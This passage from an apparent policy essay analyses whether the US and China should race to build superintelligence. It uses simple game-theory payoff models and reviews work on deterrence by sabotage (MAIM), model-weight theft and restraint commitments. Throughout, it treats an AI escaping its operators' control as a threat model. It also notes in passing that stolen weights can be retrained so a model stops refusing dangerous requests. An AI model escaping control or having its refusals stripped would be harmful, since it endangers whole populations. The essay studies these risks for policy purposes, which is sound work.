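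## Does the danger change whether a country should race?

If a government can't count on shutting down an escaped AI, it could protect its people by not building advanced AI. But a rival might build it instead, and the population would then face a stronger rival as well as the risk that the rival's AI escapes. Whether the danger is a good reason to hold back depends on what the rival does and on how bad it would be to come second.

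### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the owner can impose its will on all rivals. He writes that perhaps only nuclear weapons have given a comparable military advantage. He fears that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could conquer the world and control its own people completely. He thinks China could become competitive once its leaders take AGI seriously.

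Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes the winner safer. In a close race, each side would abandon caution for fear of the other finishing first. A country that was 12 months ahead could stop for six months to test its systems and still win. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that this plan would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a war to prevent it, and then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American rules or overthrow it without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Even a cautious government would need to know how large its lead was. If it couldn't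 see into its rival's laboratories, or suspected that spies had stolen its own models, it would be reluctant to stop for six months.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different reason for speed in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period before AGI when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the problem because rivalry makes companies and countries cut corners. They could both be right, since a short race might leave governments less time to misjudge each other and engineers less time to find out whether the AI obeys. But Kreps's argument needs an open race, and racing states have strong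 reasons for secrecy.

### A model with two states

A simple model shows how the danger could change a state's choice. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races and keeps control of its AI, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race and keep control, each gets 2, because neither gains a decisive lead and both have spent resources on the race. Loss of control gives both states 0. It happens with probability *q* if one state races, with probability *r* if both do, and never if both hold back. These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

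The table gives a state's average payoff for each combination of choices.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 × (1 − *q*) |
| Race | 4 × (1 − *q*) | 2 × (1 − *r*) |

Against a rival that holds back, holding back is better if 3 is more than 4 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* is above 1/4. Against a rival that races, racing is better if 2 × (1 − *r*) is more than 1 − *q*, which means *r* is below (1 + *q*)/2. Different risks therefore produce different games:

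| Risk of losing control | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.2 | Race (3.6 against 3) | Race (1.6 against 0.9) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.4 | Hold back (3 against 2.8) | Race (1.2 against 0.7) | Trust dilemma |
| *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.7 | Hold back (3 against 2.8) | Hold back (0.7 against 0.6) | Restraint is always best |

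In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. With the risks in the first row, both states know about the danger, but it isn't large enough to stop them from racing, so they get 1.6 instead of 3.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back, and racing if it does not. The second row shows how much trust this could take. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is better when

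3*p* + 0.7 × (1 − *p*) > 2.8*p* + 1.2 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* > 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. A government that was only 60% confident that its rival would hold back would race, even though it would much prefer that nobody did.

With the risks in the third row, a second state joining the race makes disaster so much more likely that it does better to stay out, even though it will then probably lose to its rival.

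The trust a state needs depends heavily on *q*, the risk from a single racer. With *r* still at 0.4, a state would need 92% confidence if *q* were 0.26 but only 50% if *q* were 0.4. Published estimates of the chance of losing control fall on both sides of the 1/4 threshold, and that threshold comes from invented payoffs. So this calculation can't determine which game the United States and China are in.

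Safety research could backfire. Suppose two states in the trust dilemma are both holding back, and then better safety methods reduce *q* from 0.3 to 0.2 and *r* from 0.4 to 0.3. The payoff from racing alone is now 3.2, which is more than the 3 each state gets when both hold back, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. The chance of losing control rises from zero to 30%, even though the technology has become safer. This is a reason to combine safety research with an agreement, since the research would still help if the states were going to race anyway.

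### What if defeat is as bad as losing control?

In the model, a state that loses the race gets 1, which is better than the 0 it gets in a catastrophe. Some advocates of racing would rate defeat lower. If defeat is also worth 0, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0 whether or not the rival keeps control. If it races as well, it gets 2 × (1 − *r*), so racing is the better choice unless disaster is certain (*r* = 1). Even with a 99% chance of losing control, racing would be worth 0.02 instead of 0.

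This removes the case in which restraint was always best. With *q* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.7, the states would now be in a trust dilemma, and each would need to be 75% confident that the other would show restraint. In the original trust dilemma, the required confidence would rise from 71% to about 86%. Mutual restraint could still last in both cases, because neither state would gain by racing first.

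*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If states think coming second would be infinitely bad, they race and deploy AGI early, however large the shared catastrophe might be. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare this thinking to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way about AI might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control because falling behind seems unacceptable.

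### Cutting safety to win

The two-state model fixes the probabilities, but in reality each state would decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers defeat as bad as disaster.

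Suppose the leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability, everyone knows this, and *e* is 0.5. The leader can keep its safety level at 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, which would give it about a 0.3 chance of a safe victory worth 1, or an expected value of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also has an expected value of 0.3. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would try to overtake it.

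In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1:

| Lead | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

This partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a larger lead does leave more time for safety. But enmity reduces that benefit, and a country that announces a race for dominance may create more enmity. A rival that speeds up in response would also shrink the lead.

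*Racing to the Precipice* finds that extra teams can increase the danger too, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety could win the race, while a team that knows nothing about its rivals' capabilities has less reason to think any particular cut would be enough.

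*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team 0 after a disaster assumes the disaster harms them all equally. The controlling country might be hit first, or be the only one hit. Suppose, in the two-state model, that a lone racer's AI ruins only the racer, and the state that held back keeps its payoff of 3. With *q* at 0.3, the expected payoff from holding back against a racer would rise from 0.7 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6.

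Holding back would therefore be much less frightening if the harm stayed in the country that built the AI. But racing against a rival that also races might become more attractive, because sometimes only the rival's AI would escape. Against a rival that holds back, the choice wouldn't change, because a racer that loses control gets 0 whether or not the harm spreads. A state that expected to be unharmed by its rival's AI would also have less reason to help make that AI safe. Rendall and colleagues' view that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence depends on the harm crossing borders.

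### Could rivals slow down together?

States can also watch each other and change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two AI firms that can race, pause or choose any speed in between, while safety research advances at its own fixed pace. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's AI is at or below the level that this research can make safe. Above that level, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Even if the firms pause, the risk continues until safety research catches up.

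Two firms that are level with each other can keep pace with safety research or race ahead of it. Racing makes their profits grow faster. They are better off pacing only if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least as large as the growth they would give up:

risk ≥ (1 − safety speed) × profit growth when both race

If racing would make firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, slowing down to match it would reduce that growth by 5 percentage points. The risk would have to be at least about 5% a year to justify slowing down.

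The results resemble the three cases in the two-state model. Firms race when risk is low and might either race or pace when it is intermediate, but only pacing is stable when it is high. But Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms don't have to slow down as much to stay safe. In the two-state model, by contrast, better safety methods could start a race. So safety research may help restraint if it lets states build more capable AI at the same level of risk, but may undermine it if it only makes reckless racing less deadly.

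Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information is dangerous, but its teams choose their safety level once and can't react afterwards, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to cut. When rivals can respond to each other, they can also use it to punish cheating. The United States and China will make many decisions over several years, so the newer model fits them better in this respect. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, but they designed the model for firms that care only about profit.

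### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumption behind racing, that advanced AI could give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals, but argue that this is a reason not to race. An AI strong enough to defeat a rival superpower would also threaten its own country's survival if it escaped. Escape is more likely under this assumption because AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly, before rivals could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

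They think a country would have to avoid two other dangers to win. A rival might start a war to prevent its own defeat, and the few people in charge of a superintelligence might use it to end democracy at home. These dangers grow with the power that winning would bring, which is also the reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a state might still race. In it, the United States believes that it would have a 10% chance of losing control if it built a superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad would choose the 10% risk. It would hold back if it thought that doing so could reduce the chance of China building one to less than 10%.

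They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. The threshold in the two-state model was 71%, so the optimism comes largely from how much better than racing they assume mutual restraint would be.

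That assumption also depends on how likely the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A small risk might not outweigh the gains from a successful race. Their argument is stronger when the dangers are combined. If loss of control, war and a seizure of power at home each had an independent 10% chance of ruining the winner, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is just above the 1/4 threshold.

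Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint is so valuable that states could rely on imperfect checks of each other's behaviour. They accept that states can't control AI in general this way, since military and civilian systems are too similar and inspections would expose too many secrets. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to recognise, because it would need enormous data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. This distinction may not hold if companies reach superintelligence through a long series of useful commercial products, because no obvious line would then separate the forbidden project from ordinary business.

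### Is the rival really racing?

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" in an AI race. A country could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI altogether. Earlier arms races also carried the first two risks. The third changes what a country can expect from winning, because the first to build a superintelligence may not get to decide how to use it.

They also doubt that the race has begun. At least in public, China doesn't obviously talk or behave as if it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is almost entirely the creation of people associated with the United States. Technology companies have an interest in promoting that story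 if it helps them avoid regulation.

In a trust dilemma, a false belief that the rival is racing is enough to start a race. If the United States speeds up in response to an imagined Chinese project, China may start a real one. But the public evidence can't rule out a secret programme. Katzke and Futerman expect that electricity use, chips and the movements of researchers would reveal one. A state might still hide a data centre in an industrial complex that already uses a lot of power, or describe the project as commercial.

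### How much would the winner gain?

James Fearon, the political scientist who questioned whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, disputes how much a country would gain by winning the race. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival, because the state would have to destroy all of the rival's weapons at once or stop every one from reaching its target.

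A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The rival could use decoys, cut its nuclear control systems off from other networks, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He accepts that AGI could help a state take or hold less vital territory, but he doesn't think this justifies an intensive arms race.

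Fearon's view would change the two-state model considerably. Suppose a successful lone racer gets 3.2 instead of 4, and the state that falls behind gets 2.5 instead of 1 because its nuclear weapons still protect it. With the same low risks that produced a prisoner's dilemma, restraint would now be better whatever the other state does, even though a lone racer has only a 10% chance of losing control. If the other state holds back, a state could expect 2.88 from racing and 3 from holding back. If the other state races, the figures would be 1.6 and 2.25.

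Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can predict the limits of a superintelligence. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. Someone who doubts that humans can foresee what a superintelligence could do should also doubt that its builders would stay in control.

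If Fearon is right, the Manhattan Trap argument is also weaker, because an AI that couldn't disarm a nuclear power would be less dangerous if it escaped. But the benefit of winning the race probably shrinks more than the danger. Nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their cities, and an escaped AI has no cities to lose. It might also kill many people with a pathogen or a cyberattack without having to defeat an army. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own.

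### Leaders who doubt the danger

A state acts on what its leaders believe about the risks, and those beliefs may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Dismissing it might make them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme, but also less careful with their own.

A race can start even if only one government doubts the danger. Suppose one state's leaders believe the risks are *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.2, while the other's believe they are *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.4. The first state will race whatever the second does. The second would hold back if it trusted the first to do the same. But once it expects the first to race, racing is worth 1.2 to it and holding back only 0.7, so it races too.

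The problem gets worse as more countries become able to build such systems. If five countries could build them, and each had an independent 20% chance of having dismissive leaders, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. Rendall and colleagues call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which actors disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one may determine what happens to everybody.

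Leaders can also misjudge what they would gain by winning the race. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AGI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A president who hasn't accepted Fearon's argument won't hold back because of it. The worst case is a leader who believes superintelligence would deliver world dominance but doesn't believe it could escape human control, since that leader sees the full reward for racing and little of the risk.

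### Leaders and their citizens

Even well-informed leaders may make a choice that is bad for their citizens. The two-state model treats a state as one actor with one set of payoffs, but the people who decide to race don't face the same harms as everyone else. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests.

In the trust dilemma with *q* at 0.3, citizens get an average of 2.8 if their country races against a rival that holds back, and 3 if their country holds back too. Suppose victory is worth 5 to the leader, because it brings personal power and a place in history. Racing then gives the leader an average of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, which is more than 3, so the leader prefers to race. The leader also prefers to race if they value victory at 4, like the citizens, but expect to survive a loss of control by sheltering in a bunker and so value that outcome at 1 instead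 of 0. Racing then gives the leader an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1.

Leaders may also fear defeat more than their citizens do, because it could cost them their office, freedom or lives, while most citizens might live on under foreign domination. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. A government that treats its own fall as being as bad as extinction would race in situations where many of its citizens would rather lose. But conquerors have sometimes murdered large numbers of ordinary people, and a population with good reason to expect this might want its government to accept a high risk from racing.

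Impatience could widen the gap. Fudenberg and Koh find that players who care more about the future are more willing to pace themselves. A president who will leave office in three years may get the credit for a breakthrough while a successor deals with the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the harm to society as well as their own lost profits. Voters could push a government to count that harm, but only if they knew about the project and its risks.

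Even selfish leaders have a reason to prevent a complete loss of control over AI, because they fear losing power. That fear gives them much less reason to prevent an accident that kills 50,000 people but leaves the government in place.

Citizens may also gain less from victory than their leaders promise. Fearon argues that if AGI could provide godlike powers, racing to get them first wouldn't make much sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Suppose citizens get only 2 from a victory that leaves a small group in charge, but 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival holds back, they would then be better off if their own country did too, even if there were no chance of an AI escaping control. Their leaders' choice might still depend on that chance.

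## Would other countries step in?

A leader who is willing to risk the population's safety may still fear a foreign government. Other countries could warn about a dangerous AI project, help contain it, or attack it. Their response will depend heavily on where they expect the harm to occur.

If an escaped AI would harm only the country that built it, a rival has little reason to prevent the escape. The rival might even benefit, because a government busy restoring its own power supply would find it harder to defend an ally. If the harm would spread, the rival has more reason to prevent the escape, because its own people are in danger too.

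| Where the harm would fall | What a rival may do before an escape | What a rival may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the controlling country | Keep quiet about faults it has discovered | Wait, or exploit the confusion |
| In other countries as well | Warn, share safety methods, or threaten sabotage | Help to contain the AI, or attack it |

A disaster confined to one country could still worry a rival if it ruined an important trading partner or weakened the government's control of its nuclear weapons. But few leaders would risk a war over either.

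The risk that harm will spread abroad doesn't automatically justify an attack either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's spies find a project whose AI has a 30% chance of escaping its operators. Half of all escapes would reach the rival's territory and do 100 units of harm there, so the rival's expected harm is 15 units. A warning would prevent one escape in five, which avoids 3 units of harm, but it might expose a spy, which adds 1 unit of expected harm. Sabotage would prevent four in five, which avoids 12 units, but it might provoke retaliation, which adds 20. The rival should send the warning and not sabotage the data centres. If the chance of escape were 50% and every escape would spread, sabotage would avoid 40 units of harm, twice what it adds. If no escape would spread, even the warning would risk exposing a spy for no benefit.

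Nobody could know these numbers in advance, and a foreign government that trusted its own defences might wrongly assume that the harm would not reach its country. The controlling country could get more foreign help by convincing rivals that the harm would spread, but this might also persuade them to attack.

There is some support for the hope that countries would cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the AI race and finds that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. In the exercises run by Smith and colleagues, the players wanted to work with China once they believed that an AI had acted alone.

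### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect other countries to threaten sabotage rather than offer help. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither dared to attack first.

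MAIM addresses two threats. A rival that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. A state therefore has a reason to stop the project even if it doesn't know which would happen. But if losing control would harm only the rival, a state that expected that outcome might prefer to let the project continue.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe actions that another country could take against an AI project. It would begin with espionage, which could include stealing the model. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data. After that, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physically attack the data centres, and finally widen hostilities to targets that have nothing to do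 with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They also think that great powers are already in roughly this situation, because training the most advanced models takes large data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. To keep it stable, each side would have to understand the escalation ladder, so that it didn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States would need cyber weapons good enough to make bombing unnecessary, and they would have to build data centres far from cities. They would also need to agree on which projects were destabilising and which were ordinary uses of AI, perhaps with AI-assisted inspections, and to keep advanced chips away from groups that threats wouldn't deter.

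If a rival's threat to disable the data centres works, it protects the controlling country's people as well as its rivals, because a leader who would accept a high risk of the AI escaping may be less willing to lose the data centres. If the threat fails and the rival attacks a power plant, the cyberattack could cause those people the same blackout that the rival feared from the AI.

### Would a rival know when to attack?

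A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence through hundreds of small improvements, none of which seems worth starting a war over. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They add that a rival might conceal its data centres, and that even an open project might be hard to assess from outside.

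Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such research to take months to produce a superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt the project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, thinks this red line would leave rivals too little time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and that developers can keep improving a model after its main training. A project could therefore look like ordinary software development until shortly before it produced a weapon.

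Inspections would make it easier to tell whether a state has crossed the line, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't threaten sabotage convincingly unless it knows when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to find out.

Deterrence can work without a precisely defined red line. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the example of a Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot, but it would probably go further if it were sure that none ever would. A rival could also start with minor sabotage, which would show its limits and leave time to negotiate.

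This is a good reply to the claim that vague threats are useless, but it is less reassuring about accidents. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND strategist Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia and can easily misread what it sees. A government can track aircraft on radar, but it might have to judge a rival's AI project from a stolen memo and a rise in electricity use.

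MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Foreign governments can monitor these more easily than a model's abilities. This version of MAIM would best protect the controlling country's own population, because it would stop the project before a dangerous system existed that could escape. It would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, so governments are less likely to accept it.

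### Would sabotage work?

A successful attack might only slow the project down. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one from before the sabotage. They can also repair data centres, move the work elsewhere or put the next facility underground. MIRI cites Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects kept going.

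In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi isn't sure that sabotage would cause even a few months' delay, or that the delay would be worth much. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors.

MIRI concludes from this that if sabotage can't make a project fail, a rival must threaten to punish the country by attacking things other than AI. That makes the threat more frightening, but also more likely to start a war and more dangerous for ordinary residents.

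The case for sabotage is better if its purpose is to buy time. A delay of a few months may not stop a country from eventually dominating the world, but it could give engineers time to find out whether the AI obeys. Delaney also points out that protecting a project from attack would be slow and expensive. Sabotage might not even need to succeed, since the US military might be afraid to use an American model if China merely claimed to have hidden malicious code in it.

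But covert tampering could also cause the kind of harm MAIM is supposed to prevent. Suppose foreign hackers corrupt a model's training to make it worse at weapons research, and its developers don't notice. The tampering might also make the model worse at its other tasks, which might include helping to run hospitals.

Delaney has roughly estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, either to the Americans or to an AI they couldn't control. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgements, but with estimates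 like these, someone can think each step of MAIM is more likely than not and still expect the sequence to fail.

### The danger of attacking a nuclear power

Physical sabotage of an AI project would be a preventive attack, meant to keep a rival from becoming stronger rather than to stop an imminent assault. States have usually avoided such attacks against opponents that could do them great harm. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but let China test its first bomb in 1964. Zvi notes that North Korea also gambled, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

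China and the United States can already destroy each other's cities. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even sabotage without missiles could be very risky. China's leaders might prefer possible American domination to probable nuclear war. Mazarr doubts that they would have a workable option anyway, because they would need to hit hundreds of AI-related targets, which neither country could do to the other without nuclear weapons.

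In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That seems right if the superpower recognises what is happening. But it could respond by stealing the model, speeding up its own research or offering a deal, all of which are less dangerous than an attack.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might push states into a preventive war. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

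The country that controls the AI might attack a rival to stop it from catching up, although the usual expectation is that the country behind would attack the leader. The rival's retaliation could then kill people in the controlling country, even if the AI worked perfectly.

According to a passage from the study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first country to get it will stay ahead. So warning leaders about the power of superintelligence could make them more careful with their own AI but also more willing to attack another country's. A warning about loss of control would be less likely to make them willing to attack, since it doesn't describe an advantage worth fighting over.

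### Stealing the model

A rival that can't stop a project might copy its results. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a thief who obtains them can run the model on other computers. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

Theft makes it harder for a country to slow down for safety. In Aschenbrenner's example, a country that is 12 months ahead can pause for six months and still be in front. But if a rival stole the model on the first day of the pause and kept training it at the same speed, the rival would be six months ahead when the pause ended. At half the speed, its lead would be three months. Delaney notes that China has less computing power, so it might not keep up even with a stolen model. But a government that suspected a theft might cancel the pause anyway, and its own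 people would bear the added risk of escape.

The thief might also run the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's experiments suggested that the instructions and software around a public model can make it much less likely to break into outside systems. Someone who stole only the weights wouldn't get that software, and could train the model further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

A country that stole a model would also get any misalignment in it, so theft can spread a danger that had been confined to one country. If the original developers later discovered a serious fault, they might not know that another country's ministry was using the same model, and the ministry could hardly ask them for help. An AI that escaped the thief's control could also harm people in the country where it was first built.

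A country that can steal a copy of its rival's best model has less reason to fear being left behind, and so less reason to attack. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived. But after a theft, two countries are running a system that neither may be able to control.

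This creates a conflict over how well to protect AI projects. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what a project is doing and be able to disrupt it. But a country that wants the option of pausing needs to prevent theft of its model weights. It could try to let inspectors in without exposing the weights, though that would require reliable ways to verify what a project is doing.

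### Riding out the transition

Governments could also try to make the arrival of advanced AI less dangerous without threatening anyone's data centres. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose one way to do this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. A country that can absorb an attack and recover has less reason to panic when a rival pulls ahead, and the rival has less to gain by attacking. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

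Rideout isn't designed to win the race or to limit the pace of AI progress. It would protect Americans mainly from foreign attack and from a war started in panic. It would protect them less from an American system that escaped, because data centres that can survive Chinese sabotage may still contain an AI that doesn't obey.

Protecting the AI industry might even make an escape harder to stop. Mazarr, whose own proposal resembles Rideout, would hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI infrastructure so that no enemy could disable it. But if a government's best hope of stopping an escape is to cut the power to a few known buildings, scattering the sites and giving them backup power would make that harder. The country would need its own way to shut down the sites, one that a foreign attacker couldn't use.

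Mazarr's plan covers the population much better where it calls for resilience across society, including safer infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice in operating when systems are only partly working. These measures would help people whether the failing AI was foreign or their own country's. RAND's paper on the "AI pentathlon" adds that coping well with AI accidents could give a country a strategic advantage, so even a government that cares mostly about beating its rivals would have a reason to spend money on keeping hospitals open.

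### Promising not to use the advantage

A leading country could also try to convince others that they don't need to attack it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if rivals feared it would use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states, which they call "trampling". They aren't sure such a decisive advantage is possible, but rivals might act on the fear alone.

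A promise of restraint would achieve little by itself, because an aggressive government could make it, wait until its AI made it invulnerable, and then break it. Any penalty for breaking it must therefore be large enough to matter after the balance of power has changed. A trillion-dollar deposit might seem enormous today but trivial to a country whose AI had transformed its economy. Intentions can also change. The next president may not share the current one's views, and power may change a leader's ambitions.

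Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures. The government could make public commitments that would damage its reputation if it broke them. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules they train a model to follow, and hardware could limit the development of certain capabilities. Changes to personnel, internal procedures and war powers could make it harder for officials to misuse the AI. Some measures would go further and make it difficult or impossible for a future government to trample other countries' sovereignty, even if it wanted to.

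These measures probably would not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Real rivals are likely to be less sure of both. They might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case they would only need to trust the United States to hold back until then. A moderate increase in trust could therefore be enough to prevent an attack, even without a guarantee that the promise would hold forever.

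The promises are made to foreigners, but they are meant to benefit Americans by making a damaging war less likely. Patell and Guest think restraint is plausible enough to weigh against other ways of doing this, but they don't claim it is the best. Some of the measures could also protect Americans from their own leaders. If several officials had to approve a military use of the AI, it would be harder for a president to use it against another country or to stage a coup. A rule that forbade only the overthrow of foreign governments would not protect Americans in this way.

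Restraint does much less to address the risk of an AI escaping control. A treaty doesn't bind an AI that has stopped obeying the government that signed it, and a rule about sovereignty helps only if the model follows it. Even a rival that completely trusted the American president would have a reason to attack an American system that the president couldn't control.

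## Do governments act as if the danger were real?

American and Chinese leaders both say people must keep control of AI. But as of December 2026, neither national government required developers to show they could stop their most capable systems. The European Union, California and New York had the binding rules that came closest. The US government restricted rivals' chip purchases much more strictly than it regulated the AI that American companies could build.

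### Washington's words and measures

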